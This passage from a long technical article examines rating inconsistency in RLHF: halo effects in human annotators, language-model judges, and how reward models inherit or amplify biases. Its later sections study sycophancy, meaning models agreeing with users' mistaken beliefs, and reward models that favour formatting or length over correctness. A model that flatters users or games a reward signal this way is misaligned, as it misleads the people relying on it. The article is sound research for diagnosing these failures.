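The researchers offer preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models sound more assertive. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with this method, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores without reinforcement learning. The two models also differed in size, developer and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

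All the models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the percentages above are a poor guide to current data. The bias could be smaller now, or it could be larger because annotators may rely more on tone when mistakes are harder to find.

### Planting the flaws on purpose

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) built a set of deliberately flawed machine-written answers, so they didn't have to rely on anyone to find the mistakes. They had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare the answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

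The ranking depends partly on how serious each flaw was. One wrong date is a smaller fault than an answer that stops halfway, so preferring the answer with the wrong date can be reasonable. To show that raters undervalue accuracy, an experiment has to match the flaws for seriousness, or vary the number of factual errors to find how many it takes before raters prefer the incomplete answer.

Wu and Aji then had judges compare the answers on each dimension separately, and calculated an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, for each dimension. Judging each dimension separately made the language models' evaluations much better, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations. One likely reason is that a separate question about accuracy only helps people who can find the mistakes. Hosking's crowdworkers were asked such a question and still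 missed most of the factual errors.

### Rating the criteria together or apart

Annotators could also rate each component in a separate task, without seeing the other questions. Ito and Kashima (2024) tested this in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, using 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles, all written by people. Workers on the Japanese crowdsourcing site Lancers rated coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality from 1 to 5. In one condition, each task covered a single criterion, and tasks for different criteria went online on different days. In the other, workers rated all five criteria at once, in random order. Over 500 people rated each kind of text.

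| | Reviews: apart | Reviews: together | Profiles: apart | Profiles: together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Variance across criteria (same worker and text) | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Variance across texts (same worker and criterion) | 0.95 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.91 |

Rating the criteria together barely changed the average rating, but it reduced the variance across criteria by 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles. Ito and Kashima interpret this as a halo effect. Part of the reduction occurred because workers who rated all the criteria at once gave more 3s and 4s overall, which also brought their ratings of different texts closer together. But the variance across texts fell by only 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles, so ratings converged more across criteria than across texts.

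The texts were the same in both conditions, so real correlation between the qualities can't explain the difference, but other differences between the tasks might. Workers earned two cents for one rating in a single-criterion task and five cents for five ratings in the combined task. The combined task therefore paid half as much per rating, which gave workers a reason to hurry. A worker's mood also varies from day to day, so ratings made on different days can vary more across criteria even if the worker distinguishes the criteria no better. Many people took part in both conditions, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of which condition came first.

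The study also does not establish that the separate ratings were more accurate. Ito and Kashima treated them as less biased but conceded that they may still contain some halo effect. Deciding which set is more accurate would require an outside measure, such as a professional editor's count of grammatical errors to compare with the writing-style scores.

They also built a statistical model in which each worker's personal impression of a text shifts all of that worker's ratings of it. With five workers per review, the full version raised the model's correlation score for coherence from 0.10 to 0.35 but lowered it for writing style from 0.52 to 0.33.

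### Do annotators have a settled judgment to report?

All of these experiments assume that an annotator would give roughly the same rating again if nothing had changed. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same content twice. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In 44 of those 136 cases, the request, answer and model were identical. The team attributed 25 of the 44 to the annotator having no real opinion, often because the content was trivial. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have applied a different but reasonable standard each time. For example, one person scored a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, and the reply can be seen as either balanced or evasive.

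They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is. This is closer to a component rating because it covers one quality. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Ratings of a single quality can therefore be unstable too, and splitting a form into separate questions won't fix that.

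The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Ordinary random error would not shift ratings in one direction like this. Because of this difference, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency may partly select people who use the top of the scale. Removing annotators at random would also change some close votes, so a developer should compare the filter with random removal before crediting it. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

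Annotators can also fail to notice instability in their own judgments. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) adapted an experiment on "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

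In one case, a participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet. The participant defended it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% needs careful reading. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember the other, and those who noticed something odd may not have bothered to object. Some participants who hadn't reported a swap gave explanations that matched their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness. The answers may also have been hard to tell apart, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Failing to notice a swap also doesn't mean that a participant chose at random. Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again to find out whether their original choices were stable.

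The study didn't collect component ratings, but if people can praise the accuracy of an answer they rejected a minute earlier, they may also give a correctness score that fits the choice they believe they made. A developer could test this by adding component questions to the page that shows the swapped answer. Everyone would rate the same texts and differ only in which one they believed they had chosen.

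### A template for testing annotators

A developer can combine the best parts of these designs. The table sets out two tests, one for tone and one for mismatched requests.

| | Tone test | Mismatch test |
|---|---|---|
| What to alter | How confident the wording is | The request shown above the answer |
| What must stay fixed | Every factual claim, the length and the layout | The whole text of the answer |
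| Rating that should move | Assertiveness, rated by separate people | Relevance |
| Rating that should not move | Correctness | Correctness and grammar |
| Who supplies the true answer | An expert who plants the errors, and a second who confirms them from a bare list of claims | The same |

For the tone test, each answer needs four versions: correct and cautious, correct and assertive, wrong and cautious, and wrong and assertive. The wrong leap-year answer could say that 1900 "was" or "may have been" a leap year, with the rest unchanged. Hedging slightly changes a claim, so the fact-checkers should confirm that readers would still come away with the same mistaken belief. Each annotator should see only one randomly chosen version of an answer, mixed into their ordinary work.

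Testing correct answers as well as wrong ones helps distinguish two kinds of bias. Suppose that annotators flag 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the correct ones when the tone is cautious. If an assertive tone lowers these rates to 45% and 8%, annotators have mainly become more trusting. If it lowers only the first rate, to 45%, they have become worse at telling right from wrong. Better instructions might help with the first problem, while the second probably requires more time or expertise.

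The number of judgments depends on the size of the effect that matters. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of planted errors that annotators catch, at the usual 5% significance level:

| Caught when cautious | Caught when assertive | Judgments of wrong answers needed per tone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 91 |
| 50% | 35% | 167 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 |

Planting errors takes much less work than finding them. Hosking's team found factual errors in about a fifth of the answers written without a tone instruction. At that rate, collecting 167 wrong answers would require checking more than 800 for each tone.

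The figures hold only if every judgment is independent, and judgments of the same answer by several people usually aren't. With m judgments per answer and a correlation of ρ between them, the total must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. If four people judge each answer and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so 167 judgments per tone become about 317, which requires 80 wrong answers. Using the same 80 answers in both tones should reduce the number somewhat, because differences between the answers partly cancel, but having each annotator judge many answers increases it.

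A pilot with about 20 answers is worth running first. If annotators catch nearly all of the planted errors, or almost none, tone can't make much difference, and the errors need to be made harder or easier to find.

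## Using language models to rate several criteria

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so many developers now use a language model, called a judge, to rate answers. Fatigue doesn't affect a judge, and it can score the same answer many times without access to its earlier scores. This makes it easy to repeat ratings and to test how changing an answer affects its scores. A judge's ratings can still conflict in many of the ways that people's do.

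### UltraFeedback and its two sets of scores

*UltraFeedback* (2023) argues that human comparisons are too slow and expensive to collect on a large scale, especially for open-source projects. It instead collected more than a million judgments from GPT-4 on 250,000 conversations. GPT-4 scored the answers, usually four to a prompt, on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. It also wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score out of 10.

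Some of the overall scores were wrong. dvilasuero, writing for the data-labelling company Argilla, reports that the company sorted the answers by overall score, read those at the top and found poor ones. Most of these had a perfect 10, although GPT-4's written critiques of them were highly negative. Argilla quickly found hundreds of such cases and reported a bug to the dataset's maintainers. It also told the Hugging Face team that had used the data to train a chatbot called Zephyr. The scores and critiques conflicted because the data was faulty, not because of a halo effect or an odd set of priorities.

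While waiting for a fix, Argilla ignored the overall scores and averaged the four aspect ratings. According to dvilasuero, this changed the best answer for about half of the prompts. The bug can explain only a small part of that, since 250,000 conversations with four answers per prompt make about 62,500 prompts, and even 2,000 wrong scores would affect about 3% of them. Ties for first place probably explain some of the other changes, and real differences between GPT-4's overall and aspect scores probably explain the rest.

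Argilla released Notus 7B, a chatbot trained on the averaged ratings, on 1 December 2023. It beat Zephyr on two sets of benchmarks and roughly matched it on a third. But Zephyr's data still contained the bug, so the result doesn't show that averaged aspect ratings are better than a correct overall score.

Averaging is also an aggregation rule, and it affects which answer is chosen. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that reducing UltraFeedback's four scores to one chosen answer requires a value judgment whenever helpfulness and safety conflict. The four aspects don't include safety, so an honest and accurate but dangerous answer could score well on all four.

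### How much of a verdict the criteria explain

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, introduced a measure called schematic adherence, the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its own criterion scores explain:

adherence = R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

Here o is a verdict, ō is the average verdict, and ô is the verdict that a regression predicts from the criterion scores. The team fitted a weighted sum, then a longer formula that also includes squares and products of the scores, and took the higher R². The longer formula includes every term in the weighted sum, so it always fits the same data at least as well.

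The measure was applied to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. In a single response, judges compared each answer with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

| Judge | R² with a weighted sum | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
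| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

All four judges are now old models. In the HelpSteer data, people's component scores explained 73% of the variation in their helpfulness ratings, which makes the top figure less alarming. The tasks were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

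Random variation can lower adherence. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges changed an average of 13.6% of their verdicts when they repeated an evaluation with random sampling on. If a judge picks each side about equally often, this implies a correlation of 1 − 2 × 0.136 = 0.73 between runs. Criterion scores could then explain at most about 73% of the variation in verdicts, unless they shared the verdicts' random errors. Noise of that size could account for most of the unexplained variation for GPT-4o-mini, but not for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Formatting failures may have added to the noise, since the team recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't extract a verdict.

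A missing criterion, such as tone, lowers adherence, as it does with human raters. A hidden preference for something that should not matter, such as which answer comes first, can also lower adherence, but it may not, because position could influence both the criterion scores and the verdict. Repeating the request won't expose the bias either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges in commercial use that had a retest reliability above 0.95 and a severe position bias. To detect this bias, a developer has to swap the two answers and see whether the verdict changes.

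The judge may also be following its instructions. Feuer and colleagues told judges to consider how much each criterion should count in the subject at hand. Suppose half the questions are maths and half ask for poems, and a judge rates the maths answers entirely on correctness and the poems entirely on style. If the correctness and style scores are unrelated, a single weighted sum fitted to all the questions will give each a weight of 0.5 and explain only 50% of the variation in overall scores, although the judge followed a clear rule every time. Fitting a separate weighted sum to each kind of question would explain 100%.

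In a 2026 follow-up, Feuer and colleagues attribute low adherence mainly to weaknesses in benchmark design, and less to random failures by a particular judge. Their earlier figures don't fit this very well, because adherence ranged from 0.10 to 0.74 across judges given the same questions and criteria, and DeepSeek's adherence more than doubled when it reasoned first.

High adherence does not prove that the component ratings are good, because a judge that copied one impression into all five criteria and the verdict would score a perfect 1. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, which suggests that the criteria added little separate information. Some of that correlation may be true halo, meaning that the qualities themselves tend to occur together.

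Converting verdicts into a leaderboard can hide all of this. When the team ran the same regression on the benchmark's final rankings, the weighted sum explained 99.8% of the variation. A ranking averages over hundreds of questions, so much of the noise cancels out. It also has only one row per model, and a close fit is much easier to get with so few data points.

### Comparing judges with trained people

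It is still unclear whether language model judges show more halo than people, even after a careful attempt to find out. In August 2026, Sunkavalli reported an audit of 12 judges from four providers, with hypotheses and methods registered before data collection. The main data were 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which every judge scored on five competencies.

The registered comparison used residual halo, the correlation that estimated quality and severity don't explain. It averaged 0.26 for the model judges and 0.15 for trained people, a difference just above the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the people had scored different essays from the judges, in English, and on different traits. Their average also combined one set of essays with almost no residual halo and another with 0.26.

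Sunkavalli therefore had 11 language-model judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analyzed all the scores for each set in one statistical model.

| Essays | Judges: range | Judges: median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed, with no judge showing more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. Sunkavalli doesn't conclude that judges have less halo than people, partly because the second comparison was not in the original plan. An independent review prompted it after the first result was known, and the opposite result might not have led to the same check.

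The second comparison may also favour the judges, because residual halo depends on which other raters are in the model, and 11 of the 13 raters were judges. Fitting the model with the two people and one judge at a time would be fairer, as would estimating quality from a separate set of raters.

In the audit, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on the exam's 1,000-point scale, although all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). One update, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, lowered scores by 133 points. A developer who changes judges halfway through a dataset could mistake that shift for a change in the answers.

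*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found a similar problem when ten reasoning models classified answers as accurate or inaccurate. More detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, but their accuracy rarely changed much.

Averaging a judge's repeated scores makes them more stable, but they remain too harsh or too generous. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's scores were further from a human rater's than two trained people's scores were from each other.

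### Scoring one criterion at a time

A language model writes its scores in sequence, and everything it has already written influences the next score. After giving an answer a 9 for clarity, it is more likely to give a high score for correctness. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) calls this anchoring, after the human tendency to stay close to the first number considered.

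GPT-4 rated news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance in a single response. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. The gap probably overstates how much GPT-4's earlier scores influenced its later ones, because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and such a narrow range lowers a correlation. Still, with a correlation of 0.98, GPT-4 could rarely have rated a summary as coherent but inconsistent with the article.

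The order of the criteria had a smaller effect. With GPT-3.5, the rank correlation between the model's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.40 when coherence came first and 0.37 when it came last. When GPT-3.5 wasn't shown the news article, its relevance scores still had a correlation of 0.18 with the experts', down from 0.33. Nobody can properly judge whether a summary picked out the important points of an article they haven't seen, so the model must have been using other features of the summaries, some of which correlated with the experts' relevance scores.

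Stureborg and colleagues recommended asking the model to score one criterion per response. Sunkavalli tested this on 125 of the Brazilian essays with six of the cheaper judges. Scoring each competency in a separate call cut the median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

Part of that drop may come from removing random errors that affect every score in one response, much as Maya's ratings correlated less across two sittings than within one. Sunkavalli's judges scored each essay at least three times, so this can be checked by correlating one competency's scores from the first response with another competency's scores from the second. If that also cuts the halo by half, separate calls reduce halo mainly by preventing scores from sharing the same random errors. The test measured only halo, and scores with less halo are not necessarily more accurate.

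*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on accuracy. Three inexpensive judges each made about 5,000 criterion-level judgments on material from seven benchmarks with human labels. They did this once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one request. Developers use rubric judges in benchmarks and to supply training rewards, so the cheaper method matters if it works as well.

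| Judge | Verdicts that differed between the two methods | Verdicts that changed when the whole-rubric request was repeated | Cost of separate requests compared with whole-rubric ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 1.8 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 1.2 times |

Switching methods changed more verdicts than repeating the same method did, but it rarely changed accuracy by much. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two methods were within five percentage points of each other by the study's test, and seven were inconclusive. Only two differences remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons. Both favoured the whole rubric by about six points on essays by language learners. The judges had been scoring those essays far too low, and the two that improved were less harsh when they saw the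 whole rubric. Their gains may therefore have little to do with telling the criteria apart.

These results don't contradict Sunkavalli's, because accuracy against human labels is a poor test for halo when the labels may contain halo too. One of the benchmarks was HelpSteer2, in which correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94. A judge that lets its overall impression raise the correctness score could match those labels better than one that checks the facts. Wu and Aji avoided this problem by using deliberately flawed answers, and in their test, judging each criterion separately helped language models.

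Rating one criterion per request is still the safer default when a developer wants to use the component ratings separately. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges needed 4.9 times as many requests this way, but the total cost always stayed below double. For an overall score, sending the whole rubric in one request is probably good enough.

### When a judge can replace human component ratings

A language model judge is a useful substitute for human raters when its score for each criterion depends only on that criterion. Agreement with human labels isn't enough to show this, and the agreement itself should be compared with a baseline. On HelpSteer2, always predicting the same scores matched 60% of the human labels exactly, while the three judges in the table matched between 39% and 55% when they scored one criterion at a time.

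A better test is the four-version design described for tone, this time with clarity as the feature that varies. One judge can score all four versions in separate requests. Suppose two judges give these correctness scores to the leap-year answer:

| Version | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 5 | 5 |
| Right and muddled | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong and clear | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong and muddled | 2 | 2 |

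Judge 1 deducts 3 points for getting the rule wrong and none for muddled writing, while judge 2 deducts only 1 point for getting the rule wrong and 2 for muddled writing. Judge 2's "correctness" score mostly measures clarity, so it is useful at most as a rough measure of overall quality.

Narrower questions may help a judge like this. "Does the answer say that 1900 was not a leap year?" leaves less room for a general impression to affect the rating than "How correct is the answer from 1 to 5?" But the developer has to know which facts to ask about, so this works better for a fixed set of test questions than for whatever users type.

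When several language models agree on a correctness score, they may all be making the same mistake, so using several judges is a limited safeguard. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. On Jev's most confident errors across seven sets of graded ratings, the three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. Some of the labels may be doubtful, because most of the errors on items with several human raters were on items where the raters disagreed.

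Choosing judges from different developers should help somewhat. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each used the scale. It also found that judges were more self-consistent than human experts under the same design, so a judge that passes the four-version test can probably rate a large dataset more consistently than a team of annotators. People still need to check a random sample of its scores against the facts, and repeat the check whenever the provider updates the model.

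## Testing whether a reward model inherits or amplifies the inconsistency

Unlike a language-model judge, which applies a written rubric, a reward model learns from people's choices, so its scores can reflect the raters' habits. If raters give tidy lists too much credit, the reward model may give lists about the same undue credit (inheritance) or more (amplification). A language model trained on those scores may then use lists more often than the raters would have wanted, which also counts as amplification.

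### Putting people and reward models on one scale

The comparison needs pairs of answers that the reward model did not train on, judged by the same sort of annotators who supplied its training labels. An expert scores each answer's correctness from 1 to 5, and a script records whether the answer uses a list. The developer then fits two equations to the same pairs:

log odds that people choose A = wq × (A's lead in correctness) + ws × (list in A − list in B)

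r(A) − r(B) = vq × (A's lead in correctness) + vs × (list in A − list in B)

The Bradley–Terry model treats a difference in reward as log odds, so both equations should have the same units. In practice, some reward models spread their scores much more widely than others, and the raw weights can then mislead, as in this invented result:

| | Weight of one point of correctness | Weight of a list | List ÷ correctness |
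|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Reward scores | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.67 |

The reward model's weight for lists is four times the human weight, but its weight for correctness is also double. A list is worth a third of a point of correctness to the annotators and two-thirds of a point in the reward scores, so the model has doubled the bias. To check whether chance explains the gap, the developer can redraw the pairs at random a thousand times, refit both equations each time, and count how often the gap disappears.

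The ratio can also rise because the reward model measures correctness poorly, which shrinks the denominator. A second calculation helps separate the two causes. The developer finds the single multiplier for reward differences that best predicts the human choices, applies it to the reward model's list weight, and compares the result with the human list weight. With a multiplier of 0.5, the reward model's list weight becomes 0.6, still twice the human weight of 0.3.

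Both equations have to use the same pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a reward model's reliance on a feature as the feature's coefficient in the best linear approximation of the reward, and stresses that this coefficient depends on the set of answers as well as the model. A human weight from one dataset therefore can't be compared with a reward-model weight from another.

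Counting how often a reward model scores one answer above the other can suggest amplification where there is none. If 60% of people prefer the list in a pair of otherwise equal answers, a perfect reward model scores the list higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The list then gets the higher score every time, so comparing 60% with 100% makes a faithful model look badly biased.

Choosing test pairs by their human verdicts causes other problems. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set called Arena-StyleConflict from public votes on chatbot answers. It keeps pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and used at least as much formatting. Because voters rejected the longer answer in every pair, even a reward model with exactly their taste for length would get some pairs wrong. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases in 50 pairs per reward model. It keeps a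 candidate bias only where the model's preference differs from the human one and edits to the answers support the explanation, so it will tend to miss biases that people and the reward model share.

The developer also has to decide which features to test. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) identifies, without a preset list, the features that annotators reward. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal representation of a text into features that people can often name. In seven datasets, a small number of these features accounted for most of the preference signal. Those features would be good candidates for the two equations.

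### Models that score several attributes

When a reward model predicts separate scores for correctness, clarity and other attributes, a developer can correlate those scores across held-out answers and compare the result with the correlation in human ratings. The human correlation should leave out the effect of passing moods, which no model can predict from the text. In Maya's audit, the fair benchmark for a model trained on her alone is therefore the corrected correlation across her two sittings (0.63). For a model trained on many people like her and Ines, it is the correlation across annotators (about 0.55).

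A correlation of 0.9 between the predicted scores would be well above either benchmark, but the model may not have learned a halo effect. Suppose it can assess clarity from the text but can't check facts at all. Its best prediction of an answer's correctness is then 0.55 times the answer's clarity, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The two predicted scores correlate at exactly 1, although the human ratings correlated at 0.55.

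Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train an overall score and several attribute scores on one shared representation. They prove that a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score, assuming the overall and attribute scores are positively related. This may be useful for ranking answers, but it does not show whether the predicted attribute scores are more strongly correlated with each other than the human ratings were.

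The four-version test described for judges can determine whether a particular reward model distinguishes correctness from clarity. The model does if a planted error lowers predicted correctness without changing predicted clarity, however strongly the two correlate in ordinary answers.

### Why a well-fitted reward model keeps the raters' bias

Inheritance follows from the way reward models learn. Take one pair of answers, and let p be the share of people who choose A and d the difference r(A) − r(B). Write σ(d) for the Bradley–Terry probability, 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The average training penalty for this pair is

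−p × ln σ(d) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this penalty with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The penalty is lowest where the slope is zero, so training pushes σ(d) towards p, and d towards ln(p/(1 − p)). If people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, that quantity equals

wq × (A's lead in correctness) + ws × (list in A − list in B)

A reward model that fits the choices perfectly therefore has the weights wq and ws, including whatever part of ws is undue. If ws is 0.3, the model adds 0.3 to the score of every answer with a list, because no other value reproduces the vote shares. More labels would make the estimate of ws more precise but would not move it closer to zero.

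Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to raters who work under stress. If stress shifts judgments randomly around a stable preference, the shifts average out. If it persistently shifts them in one direction, averaging doesn't remove the bias, even when the raters work independently. The paper presents a hypothesis and an audit plan, but no evidence that stress has had this effect.

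The derivation also explains a less obvious result about sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that a well-fitted reward model favours agreeing answers on average exactly when the average log odds in the human choices favour them. A majority of votes isn't enough. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes against each of nine corrections and 1% against a tenth, superb correction. It wins 54% of the votes overall, but its log odds are 0.41 in nine pairs and −4.60 in the other. These average −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours the corrections on average.

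All of this assumes plenty of data and a reward model that can detect everything the raters responded to. If the model can't detect some of it, the model can give style more weight than the raters did.

### A style cue in place of a quality the model can't read

Checking whether an answer is factually correct is harder than noticing that it contains a list. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) separate attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factuality, from "spurious" ones that merely accompany it, such as length and formatting. They point out that standard training does not require a reward model to tell the two kinds apart.

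The omitted-variable formula gives the size of the effect. If a model can't read quality, the weight it gives to style becomes

style weight in the model = ws + wq × δ

where δ is the average rise in quality that goes with one unit more of style. Measure both in standard deviations, and suppose that people give quality a weight of 1 and style a weight of 0.2. If better answers also tend to be better formatted, with δ = 0.5, the model's style weight is 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.7, or three and a half times the human weight. The formula is exact for linear regression. In a Bradley–Terry model, the quality that remains unread acts as extra noise and shrinks the result to about 0.6, which is still three times too high.

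Ordinary accuracy tests won't detect this. As long as well-formatted answers are better on average, a model that relies on formatting predicts people's choices as well as any other model that misses the same errors. The model's error appears when good formatting no longer indicates a better answer, for example when a language model has learned to put its mistakes in a list. The expert's correctness scores reveal the difference in the two equations, and pairs with planted errors reveal it more clearly.

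A reward model can also have preferences that were not in the labels. Developers usually build one by adapting an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the choice of starting model affects which answers the reward model scores highly. They asked ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom. The language models showed the same differences before reward training. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the differences persisted.

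Someone who compares a single reward model with its raters could mistake such a preference for amplification. One useful control is to train two reward models on the same labels but from different starting models. If a bias appears in only one of them, it can't come from the labels alone.

### When 60–40 becomes every time

A reward model that has learned a 60–40 preference for lists still assigns the list a 60% chance of winning. The preference hardens when somebody uses the scores to decide what a language model should write. The training procedure usually raises the reward while penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result is

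new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

If the language model was equally likely to write two answers, and the one with a list has a reward 0.41 higher, the odds of that answer over the other become (0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

| Strength of the penalty, β | How often the trained model uses the list |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The language model reproduces the raters' split when β is 1, but when β is 0.1, two-fifths of the raters almost never get the format they prefer. Doubling every reward score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank all answers identically can lead to different language models.

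Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work showing similar amplification in image classifiers, which linked certain activities with one gender more often than their training data did. A later study found that the strength of this amplification varied with model size, the amount of data and the length of training, so a test on one reward model may be a poor guide to another.

### Choosing the best of ten

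Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. The language model writes several answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. Suppose the score is

score = 0.8 × quality + 0.6 × style

where quality and style are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The score then also has a standard deviation of 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Quality makes up 0.8 of that and style 0.6, so choosing the best of ten raises quality by 0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23 standard deviations and style by 0.6 × 1.54 = 0.92.

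| Answers to choose from | Average highest score | Rise in quality | Rise in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.50 |

The reward model's weights are the same in every row, but style rises almost three times as much when the model chooses from ten answers as when it chooses from two, the number a human rater compares. If users gain nothing from the extra style, they are worse off than they would be with a score based on quality alone, which would have raised quality by 1.54.

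The problem gets worse when the answers are about equally good, because the selection then depends mostly on style. This may happen when a strong model answers an easy question. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.3 times its earlier value and that of style stays the same, choosing the best of ten answers raises style by 1.43 standard deviations but quality by only 0.17 of its original standard deviation.

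Shapira and colleagues give a general formula for any behaviour g, such as agreeing with the user's mistake:

change in g = n × covariance of g with U^(n−1)

Here U is an answer's rank by reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Suppose agreeing answers rank 0.1 higher on average than corrections. If the language model agrees half the time, choosing the better of two answers raises the agreement rate from 50% to 55%. If it agrees only 2% of the time, the rate rises by 0.4 percentage points, because few of the answers to choose from agree.

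Average scores reliably predict whether selection will raise or lower agreement with the user only when selection is weak. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user and always score 1, while the other half agree and score 0 nine times in ten and 2 the rest of the time. Corrections then score 1 on average, and agreements score 0.2. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten answers reduces agreement from 50% to 40%. But among 50 answers, at least one is usually an agreement that scores 2, so agreement rises to 92%. A developer should therefore test at the strength of selection that the finished system will use.

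### Style bias in people and in reward models

Early research on reward-model bias mostly studied length. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this research found that learned rewards rose with length and that language models trained on those rewards became wordy. Developers have since curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (about 184 words), a correct answer (about 171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477 words). An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at choosing the short correct answer over the wrong one, but it often chose the padded answer over the wrong one. Several newer models were more likely to favour the wrong answer when the correct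 one was padded, a tendency they can't simply have inherited from raters who like length.

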